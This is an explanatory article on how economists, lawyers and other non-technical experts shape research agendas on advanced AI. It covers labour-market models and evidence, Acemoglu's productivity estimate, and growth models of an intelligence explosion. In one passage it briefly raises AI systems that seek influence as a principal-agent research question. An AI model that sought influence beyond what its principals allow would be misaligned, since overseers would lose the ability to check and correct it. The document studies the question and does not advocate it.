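# Economists, Lawyers and Other Non-Technical Experts in Shaping Research Agendas on Advanced AI

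## The experts, the questions and what a research agenda does

Research on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began in computer science, and computer scientists still do most of it. Economists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists have since joined them. Some study how AI affects wages or courts, while others have tried to change what AI researchers work on. Their involvement raises the question of who decides which problems of advanced AI researchers study, and why people who do not build it should have a say.

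These people are usually called "non-technical experts", meaning specialists trained outside computer science. The label is slightly misleading, since economic growth theory is as mathematical as machine learning. Some people have also worked in both technical and non-technical fields. Matt Botvinick was a senior director of research at Google DeepMind and a professor of neural computation at Princeton. He then took a fellowship at Yale Law School, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has recruited him to lead its institute's work on AI and the rule of law.

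A research agenda states which questions deserve work, in what order and by what methods. Anyone can write one, but it takes effect when money, jobs or prestige are attached to it. What the drafters leave out matters as much as what they include, and they rarely describe how they chose. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues do so in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. They collected proposals from meetings in 2023 between researchers who usually work apart, some on AI's present harms and some on its future dangers. They then dropped ideas that called for no new research, ideas with little support among the participants, and ideas that no contributor was available to discuss in depth. The last filter is reasonable, but it tends to remove questions for which no specialist is present.

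An agenda can also shape the technology. In July 2026 the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT attacked the industry's focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that he called it "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". Acemoglu was defending a statement, signed by hundreds of economists and others, that urged leaders to steer AI towards complementing people. But economists do not all agree. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution ridiculed the statement, arguing that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing.

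### Two claims in every forecast

The case for outside input is that every forecast of AI's effects combines a claim about what machines will be able to do, how reliably and at what cost, with a claim about how firms, courts, governments and ordinary people will respond. The same machine can have different effects depending on that response. Suppose AI learns to do half the work of a hypothetical bookkeeping trade that employs 100 people. If clients hand over all of that half and want no more bookkeeping than before, 50 jobs remain. If tax law requires a person to redo half of what the machine has done, 75 remain. If there is no such law, but the price falls and clients buy twice as much bookkeeping, all 100 remain.

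Claims about the response rely on evidence such as payroll records, case law, the history of earlier technologies and experiments on people. The methods for working with this evidence take years to learn and are not part of training in machine learning. So engineers who write an agenda alone will either leave the response out or guess at it.

Some engineers agree that economists are better placed to judge how AI will affect jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could disrupt as many as half of entry-level jobs in fields such as law and finance within one to five years. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's AI chief, replied that Amodei knew nothing about how technological revolutions affect labour markets. "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic," LeCun wrote, according to Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs*, and he told readers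 to listen to economists instead. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he added that company heads also have a vested interest in talking up the power of what they sell. But he went against his own advice in the same interview by making a labour-market forecast, calling the idea that AI will erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid".

The spread of economists' estimates shows how much the second claim matters. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, whose scenarios reach economic growth of 18% a year. The figures measure different things, and a scenario is not a prediction, but converting them to the same units would not close the gap. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*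 (2026) traces the range of views among growth economists to different assumptions about which tasks AI covers, how fast it spreads, how firms reorganise around it, and whether it speeds up innovation; only the first of these is mainly about the technology.

The technical half is also hard. After a conference on AI in October 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham reported in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) that participants kept saying the field lacked forecasts of economic impact, better theory and better measures of what AI systems can do. The two halves also affect each other, because companies train their models for work that somebody will pay for.

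### Jobs, explosions and the role of humans

The field's vocabulary contains the same division. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) point out in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that this term describes an outcome, while AGI describes the technology. Whether AGI would be transformative is therefore an open question, and a good part of it concerns institutions.

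The technical part of a question about jobs is which tasks an AI system can do, how well and how cheaply. Economists fit the answers into a task-based model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks, each done by people or by machines. They use the model to measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, cited by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, analyzed over 18,000 tasks and estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would significantly affect at least half the tasks in 19% of US jobs and at least a tenth of the tasks in 80% of them. Readers often mistake such figures for job losses. Estimating the effect on employment also requires answers to the social part of the question: whether employers redesign the work, whether the law requires a person to do it, what customers will accept and how much more they buy when the price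 drops.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, with each gain speeding up the next. Whether AI systems can write the code, choose the experiments and find better algorithms is a technical question. The rest is a question about production, because research uses several inputs and AI may make only some of them cheap. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as computing power. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, a growing supply of AI researchers can keep raising output even if the supply of chips is fixed. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips eventually limits output. Economists would then call chips a bottleneck,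 meaning an input or step that limits the whole process however cheap the others become.

Bottlenecks can also lie outside hardware. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises a chapter by Ben Jones in a conference volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists. Jones argues that even unlimited machine intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption. An intelligence explosion that reached the wider economy would show up in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. How far chips can replace researchers is both a technical and a social question. People who work in laboratories know the answer at first hand, while economists contribute the concept of substitution, ways of estimating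 it, and long practice in asking what happens to a system when one quantity grows without limit.

The technical part of the question about humans' future role is fairly small. It covers whether there is any work that machines will be unable to do, and how much computing the rest requires. The social part includes who owns the machines, what governments tax once wages dwindle, whether people will still want a human nurse or teacher, and how people spend their days. A central measure is the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers. It can fall towards zero while people still have jobs, if income from machines grows much faster than wages. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "Grand Challenges", including income distribution, decision-making power and human well-being. Better knowledge of neural networks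 would not settle any of these three. The agenda also appeared in 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, so it was addressed to the people who build AI as well as to economists.

### Requests from inside AI safety

Some of the earliest invitations to outsiders came from AI safety researchers. In 2019 one of them, Richard Ngo, published *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, a list of 30 questions whose answers would help technical safety work but would probably require expertise from other fields. Six are about understanding the safety problems, eleven about solving them, seven about forecasting, and six about how the research community runs itself. Ngo thought the questions about understanding the problems were especially vital, and that people from many academic backgrounds could plausibly answer them.

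The questions on Ngo's list are more specific than the usual calls for interdisciplinary work. One is how strong the economic pressures are to build very general AI systems rather than narrow ones. Another is whether worries about AI systems that seek influence can be restated as principal-agent problems, the economist's term for cases where one party acts on behalf of another who cannot fully check what it does. Others are which methods from the study of animal brains would help researchers see what goes on inside an AI system, and what the field could learn about testing from aerospace engineering. The list met only part of the definition of an agenda, though, because it came with an invitation to get in touch but no grants or jobs.

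Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI, divides this problem into three tasks: defining human values, collecting data about them, and finding algorithms that learn reliably from the data. Only the third belongs to machine learning, since the first two depend on people, who have limited knowledge, reason with biases and may answer differently when a question is reworded.

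One method they proposed was debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. Their intuition was that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers than they would unaided, but leave judges below it more biased than before. To test this, they proposed experiments without any AI, in which people would play the debaters. They believed that designing these experiments required more than a background in machine learning.

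Lawyers and contract theorists also had ideas relevant to AI alignment. An incomplete contract is an agreement that cannot cover every situation, so courts, norms or later bargaining fill the gaps. Anyone who writes instructions for an AI system is likewise unable to cover every situation. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, is relevant to alignment because it gives the company that builds an AI system a reason to care how the system behaves.

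### The case against outside input

The objection to involving non-technical experts is that they misjudge the technology, and that a field loses time and focus by making room for them. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) makes the first objection most sharply. He argues that an economics education gives people separate intuitions about labour and capital, and that AGI would violate both because it could found companies, do research and learn new skills without a human. Economists know that certain things never happen in real economies. Byrnes thinks they treat this as proof that AGI is absurd, when they should ask whether AGI would make those things happen.

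Byrnes relies on his own reading and conversations rather than a survey, but accounts from some economists support his claim. In the comments on the post, a professor of economics described colleagues who tacitly assume that AI will always be a tool in people's hands. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would follow if computers could do everything humans can. Another commenter disagreed with Byrnes about the cause, arguing that economists and AI safety researchers differ mainly in what they expect AI to be able to do, and that the principles of economics don't mislead anyone.

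Some people worry that a broader field could lose focus. *Thoughts On Expanding the AI Safety Community*, an essay broadly in favour of recruiting from other professions, concedes that a larger community could bring competing agendas and be harder to coordinate. A reader added that it might lose sight of existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably final. In *Economists, mobilize*, joelbkr, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wants economists to work first on when AI will sharply speed up AI research and how soon superintelligence might follow. He calls studies of how earlier AI systems affected some group of workers "very much not first-order".

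Yet that essay is meant to recruit economists. Its author thinks the field is so shallow that they could quickly make frontier contributions, and he suggests randomised trials of AI in real technical work as an obvious place to start. He criticises the questions economists choose, and they will choose better ones if they talk to people who know the technology. Byrnes also has no objection to an economist who says that AGI would have enormous consequences but probably will not arrive soon, provided the economist admits to siding with one group of AI experts against another on a matter outside economics. He grants that many computer science professors, and many of the people trying to build AGI, are deeply mistaken about its consequences. If economists misjudge the technology and technical experts misjudge its consequences, they have reason to work together.

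The organisers of the NBER conference at Stanford in September 2025 used a simpler form of joint work, asking economists to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI exists, and work out what follows in their own specialities. This removes the blind spot Byrnes describes, but if the assumed technology is the wrong one, the economics built on it is wrong as well. A more demanding form keeps the two sides in contact while the technology changes, though the social analysis may still be weak. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a 2026 guide for economists entering the field, warns that economic forecasts have a mixed record and that there is very little anyone can say about the social world.

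### How influence travels

Outsiders have influenced AI research in several ways. Researchers can borrow a model from another field without involving the people who devised it, as when the 2026 guide presents alignment as a principal-agent problem, with the operator as principal and the AI as agent. Meetings bring outsiders and AI researchers together, and the 2015 Puerto Rico conference was an early example. Grants influence what researchers who need funding work on. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) allocates $200 million to five priority areas for outside researchers. AI companies also hire outside experts. Irving and Askell announced in 2019 that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists, and Anthropic has since hired Korinek, who is on leave from his university, and Zoë Hitzig, whose task is to connect the company's economics work to the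 training of its models. These grants and posts weaken LeCun's point about vested interests, because the company with the interest now pays the economists. Governments can also appoint economists and lawyers to official panels that advise the people who write the rules.

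## Jobs: how economists turn AI capabilities into questions about work

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States instead grew by about 10% over the decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers had 7,469 openings for radiologists, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that the number of radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034,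 compared with 3% for all occupations.

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton speak, argues that Hinton's forecast that AI would take over the task of diagnosis was within his expertise, but that his advice to stop training people depended on many things outside it. In 2025 Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

Radiologists' work depends on more than how well a machine reads scans. Besides reading scans, they consult with other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when a machine takes over one or two tasks in a complex job, people spend more time on the others. There were also more scans to read, because the population aged and AI tools made imaging faster and cheaper. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Medicare and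 Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

The outcome at a Chinese company was closer to what Hinton expected. *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) is a study of iKang, a chain of more than 150 check-up clinics that interprets 7 to 8 million medical images a year. An AI system now reads every scan first and marks suspicious areas, then a radiologist reviews the whole image and decides. iKang estimates that this halved reading time, which on its own would let 200 radiologists do the work of the original 400. The company also moved most of the reading from local branches to 16 regional centres and paid bonuses for extra readings. It now has 160 radiologists, mostly the more experienced ones, at higher salaries. Their job had consisted almost entirely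 of reading scans, whereas radiologists in American hospitals had a broader one. Most of iKang's customers come through employers who buy annual check-ups for their staff, so cheaper reading probably brought in few extra patients, while demand for scans in American hospitals kept growing.

### How the task-based model works

Economists explain such differences with the task-based model, which Acemoglu developed with Pascual Restrepo, among others. In the model, a firm has a list of tasks and assigns each one to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. If a worker earns *w* an hour and completes *a* units of a task in that time, each unit costs *w/a*. If a machine costs *r* an hour and completes *b* units, each unit costs *r/b*. The firm automates the task once *r/b* drops below *w/a*. It may therefore use a machine that is worse than a person at the task, or decide against a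 better one because it is too expensive.

Suppose a hospital's radiologists spend 60% of their hours reading scans and 40% on everything else, and AI halves the reading time. Work that used to take them 100 hours now takes 70. Economists call this loss of work "displacement", and people who infer unemployment from a demonstration of AI usually consider only this effect.

But the same change makes each examination cheaper, which is the productivity effect. If radiologists' time were the only cost and the hospital passed on the whole saving, the price would fall by 30%. The effect on jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The hospital would need 100 hours again if it carried out about 43% more examinations, since 1 divided by 0.7 is about 1.43. Its customers would then spend as much in total as they did before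 the price cut. The hospital needs more radiologists than before if total spending rises, and fewer if it falls. Money that customers save on examinations goes to other goods and supports jobs there, though not necessarily for radiologists.

Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, said that AI tools he had built in two federal offices helped to increase demand for economists, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is one person's account of his own tools, but a count of automated tasks would have suggested that demand would fall.

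Automation also creates new tasks. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found employees doing "meta-work", meaning monitoring AI agents and building tools that make the agents' work visible. Forecasts are weakest on new tasks because researchers can go through a list of existing tasks and ask which ones AI could do, but have no such list for tasks that people haven't invented yet.

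In 2026 Anthropic's economists built a model of the US economy in 2030 on the same foundations. Their *Scenarios for our Economic Future* illustrates the model with the work of a nurse. AI leaves some of the nurse's tasks unchanged, helps with others, takes over others and adds new ones. In scenarios where the economy grows at up to about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. Wages and job prospects for knowledge workers suffer only in scenarios where growth is faster than any in economic history, although society as a whole is then far richer.

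### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu used the task-based model in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate how much AI would add to total factor productivity over ten years. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same method with its own inputs and reduces the calculation to two factors: the share of economic activity that AI affects and the cost saving where firms adopt it. For example, if a task accounts for 10% of a firm's costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the firm's total costs fall by 2%. Producing the same output for 2% less is a productivity gain of about 2%.

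Acemoglu assumed that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within the decade. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy. He based the cost saving on experiments in which AI tools cut the labour needed for a task by an average of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of costs, so the saving on total costs is about 14.4%. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives 0.0066, a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. If the cost saving is one percentage point higher, the gain is 0.71%, the other figure commentators often quote.

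All of these inputs come from older technology. The exposure figure rests on ratings of what models like GPT-4 could do. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, not language models. The experiments tested early chat assistants, with a person in charge of every reply. Anthropic (2026) reported that by June 2026 people were increasingly using Claude as an agent for long tasks. For blog posts, the median conversation in a chat window or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, took 13 exchanges, compared with a single human prompt in the median session in Claude Code, its agent for programmers.

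The 23% is probably the most outdated input. If firms automate half of the exposed tasks, AI affects 10% of the economy and the gain rises to 1.4%. If they automate every exposed task, the gain is 2.9%, still under 0.3% a year. So faster adoption alone cannot raise Acemoglu's estimate enough to imply an economic transformation. That would take many more exposed tasks, much larger savings on each, or effects that the formula leaves out.

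*Contra Acemoglu on AI* accepts that the formula follows from the model, but objects that a paper about AI's effects on the whole economy leaves out the most important ones. Its main example is research. Productivity growth could double if more fields came to advance through deep learning that uses a lot of computing power. The objection is a good one, because the formula measures the gain from a one-off reduction in the cost of existing tasks and has no term for AI that speeds up discovery. But it does not show that AI will speed up discovery, which is a separate question with its own models. Acemoglu's figure is best read as the gain from making some of today's office work cheaper with 2023 tools.

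### From exposure to use

Acemoglu's calculation required a number for exposure, and researchers turned the task-based model into a tool for measuring it. The scores that he and many others use come from Eloundou and colleagues, who went through the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. They asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task counts fully if the model can do this by itself, and half if it would need additional software built around it. For example, a job with ten equally important tasks, of which three count fully and four count half, scores (3 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.5.

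Scores like these have a poor record of predicting employment. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) describes a prominent earlier attempt that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

Since 2025 the Anthropic Economic Index has added data on what people do with AI. Software matches anonymised conversations with Claude to tasks in the Labor Department's database. It also labels each conversation as automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input, or augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. Anthropic (2026) added five measures in January: the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy the user gives Claude, how often Claude succeeds, and whether the purpose is work, study or personal. The June edition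 sampled conversations every day instead of one week at a time, and linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 users.

Anthropic found that computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage but only 4% of US employment. In the survey, over a third of respondents expected that within a year AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks on its own. Respondents also said AI could already do more of their work than their occupations' usage data showed. But the respondents use Claude regularly, and only 12% are women. The Index covers one company's customers, so an occupation can look unaffected by AI because its members use a different product.

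OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI on samples of real work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote assignments based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites an early score of up to 47%, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. This does not mean that AI could replace 71% of professionals. The assignments also come with full instructions and end with a single delivery, so the test does not measure how well AI can find out what a client wants, which is part of most jobs.

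### The evidence on employment

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August with ADP records through June 2026, follows the same firms over time and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compares workers of different ages. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, which counts against explanations that would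 affect everyone in an occupation equally.

Young workers' employment also varied with how people used Claude. It fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, but not where they mostly used it for help with their work. In those occupations, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, but complements knowledge that people pick up on the job.

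They rightly avoid calling any of this a causal estimate. In their regressions, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to 9 points after accounting for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees, and to 8 points, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, after also accounting for interest rates and remote work. Education may be the real explanation, or it may be the route by which AI has its effect. Exposed and other occupations had also diverged around the pandemic, before ChatGPT, so factors other than AI can produce a gap. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Other evidence is more consistent with an AI effect. Exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later decline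 took them below it, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than firing more of them. In the ADP data, young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate, but firms hired fewer new ones. Similarly, Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find a job. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These interviews cover only Anthropic's customers, but they agree with data that Anthropic did not produce.

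This makes the choice of measure important. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to track AI-related job loss. These claims can reveal layoffs quickly, but a graduate who never got a first job generally can't file one.

Other economists looked for an effect and did not find one. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the mix of occupations in the whole US workforce. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people in the jobs most at risk should be falling. The lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment in its October 14, 2026 analysis, according to EconoTimes. It also found that shifts in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

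Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the group that people worry about most. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job.

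### Why the findings can all be true

The payroll study and the Yale analysis differ mainly in which workers they examine. In November 2022, about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample were in the exposed occupations. The group then lost 11% of those jobs, which cut its employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset most of that loss, so the group's total employment fell by 1.9%. Because the age group is less than a tenth of the sample, the jobs lost in exposed occupations come to at most about 0.6% of all employment in the data, spread over three and a half years. A loss that size can go unnoticed in a national total, even though it is large for the group.

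Fairlie and Wu's result also fits, though less directly. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a shop manager counts as a loss in the payroll study's exposed occupations, but is not unemployed. Their comparison also covers graduates in every field, including those that AI has hardly touched. Kaymak and the Yale lab are harder to reconcile, since one finds a link with unemployment and the other does not. They may measure AI differently. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that results can depend on which measure of AI a researcher picks. It adds that exposed occupations differ from others in how much employers over-hired for them during the pandemic and how easily people can do them from home. Compatible findings do not prove that AI caused the fall in young people's hiring. The evidence makes AI a plausible cause of a narrow effect, but so far does not support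 claims of mass unemployment.

Speeding up one task a lot can also raise output by much less. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a software release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The total effort per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, so the same team can produce about 30% more releases. These numbers are invented, but the effect is similar whenever the task makes up well below 100% of the work.

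Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as one of the things that may not speed up. It had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by August 2026, when the AI agents that employees used interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Junior technical positions also made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and its hiring managers put more weight on judgment and less on the ability to carry out technical work. Anthropic is not a typical employer, but other employers may see similar changes later.

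Exposure is also a poor guide to who would suffer from losing a job. Manning and Aguirre combined it with an index of adaptive capacity, which reflects workers' savings, their age, how well their skills transfer and how many jobs there are nearby. They found, according to Agrawal and colleagues' introduction to the NBER volume, that highly exposed workers tend to be better able to adapt than others, since many have well-paid professional jobs. But 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, combine high exposure with low capacity to adapt. This estimate measures vulnerability rather than job losses, so it does not conflict with the Yale lab's finding either. It also identifies a different group from the payroll study, since a 58-year-old secretary may have much less time to retrain than a 24-year-old programmer who cannot find a first job.

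### The research questions that result

Researchers who ask whether AI can do a job end up with better benchmarks. Studying how the tasks in a job fit together raises questions that no benchmark covers, such as how much more of each service people would buy if it became cheaper. The imaginary hospital needed 43% more examinations to keep its staff, and for most exposed occupations nobody has a reliable estimate of the corresponding number.

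Another question is how people will become experts if AI does the work that beginners learn from. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared. iKang's savings depend on experienced radiologists, who learned by reading the routine scans that AI now reads first. Each firm gains by hiring fewer beginners and leaving the training to others, so a shortage of experts may appear only years later and across a whole profession.

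The distinction between automation and augmentation has also become a question about product design. When Anthropic compared conversations that all used Sonnet models, users gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. People who choose Claude Code may already want to delegate more. But if the design itself makes a difference, AI companies have some influence over whether a given capability replaces people or helps them. Researchers could test the effect of design by giving similar workers different versions of a product.

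Labour economists still lack a convincing way to isolate AI's effect on employment. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not is unreliable because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, adopters differ from other firms to begin with. Firms may also cut hiring because they expect to buy AI later, and a firm that adopts AI may take customers from one that does not, so that the job losses appear at the firm without AI. Restrepo has extended the model to a world in which machines can do all the work, where the main question is how much wages are worth. His analysis suggests that the order in which tasks become automatable on the way there affects how hard the adjustment is for workers, and AI laboratories influence that order when they choose which skills to train next.

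## Intelligence explosions: how growth theory became a test of the idea

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

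Good's conclusion does not follow, because his argument doesn't specify how fast each improvement happens. If each machine takes twice as long to design its successor as the previous machine took, machines keep improving forever but progress still slows down. Feedback of this kind is also common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips, which power better tools for designing chips. An intelligence explosion depends on whether each gain speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. In 1995 Charles Jones published a model of how research effort turns into productivity growth, which economists have since adapted to AI. The model turns Good's claim into a condition on numbers that researchers can try to measure.

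### When progress speeds up

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computing power can achieve. Let S be research effort. The model says that

growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers join. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If it is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as A grows. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same team can achieve by 29%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that steady growth has needed ever more research effort in industries from farming to semiconductors.

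Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Replacing S with A gives A^λ × A^(−β), or A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, it falls, even though AI does all the research. If they are equal, the software improves at a constant percentage rate.

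Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, a difference of 0.2. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months and the third about nine. The sum 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … approaches about 7.7, so infinitely many doublings would take about 7.7 years. Real software cannot improve without limit, so the equation must stop holding before then, though it does not indicate when. If it held for the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement would take less than six years.

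If the difference is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The first ten doublings then take about 20 years in total, and the eleventh takes four years. The software keeps improving, but there is no explosion. A modest change in two exponents can determine whether an explosion happens, and Good's argument is compatible with both outcomes.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up while human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay constant, a condition that is easier to test. This acceleration may be temporary, in which case they call it a "growth spurt". If AI speeds up work on one part of the software, the parts it cannot improve eventually slow overall progress. Some parts are also close to a natural limit.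 For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Economists can estimate the exponents from past growth rates. When A grows at a steady rate, the effect of growing research effort exactly offsets the effect of ideas getting harder to find, so λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of A divided by that of S. If software has improved faster than research effort has grown, λ is greater than β. Cunningham and colleagues take software efficiency to have tripled each year, while AI companies' staff and their computing power for experiments also roughly tripled, which puts the ratio at 1, exactly on the borderline.

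### Bottlenecks in research

The derivation treats research effort as a single quantity that AI can supply in full. Older work in economics gives reason to doubt this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) model AI as a continuation of the automation that began with looms and steam engines. They apply the economist William Baumol's observation that activities whose productivity hardly rises take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Growth may then depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

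Benjamin Jones (2025), one of the three, applied the idea to individual research fields. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. In a simple case where a project's tasks follow one another, if AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people, the project takes 28% of the original time, so research goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI becomes infinitely fast at the same tasks, research goes only 5 times as fast. But if AI stays ten times as fast as people and does 95% of the work, research goes 6.9 times as fast. Extending AI to more tasks can therefore speed up research more than making it faster at the ones it already does.

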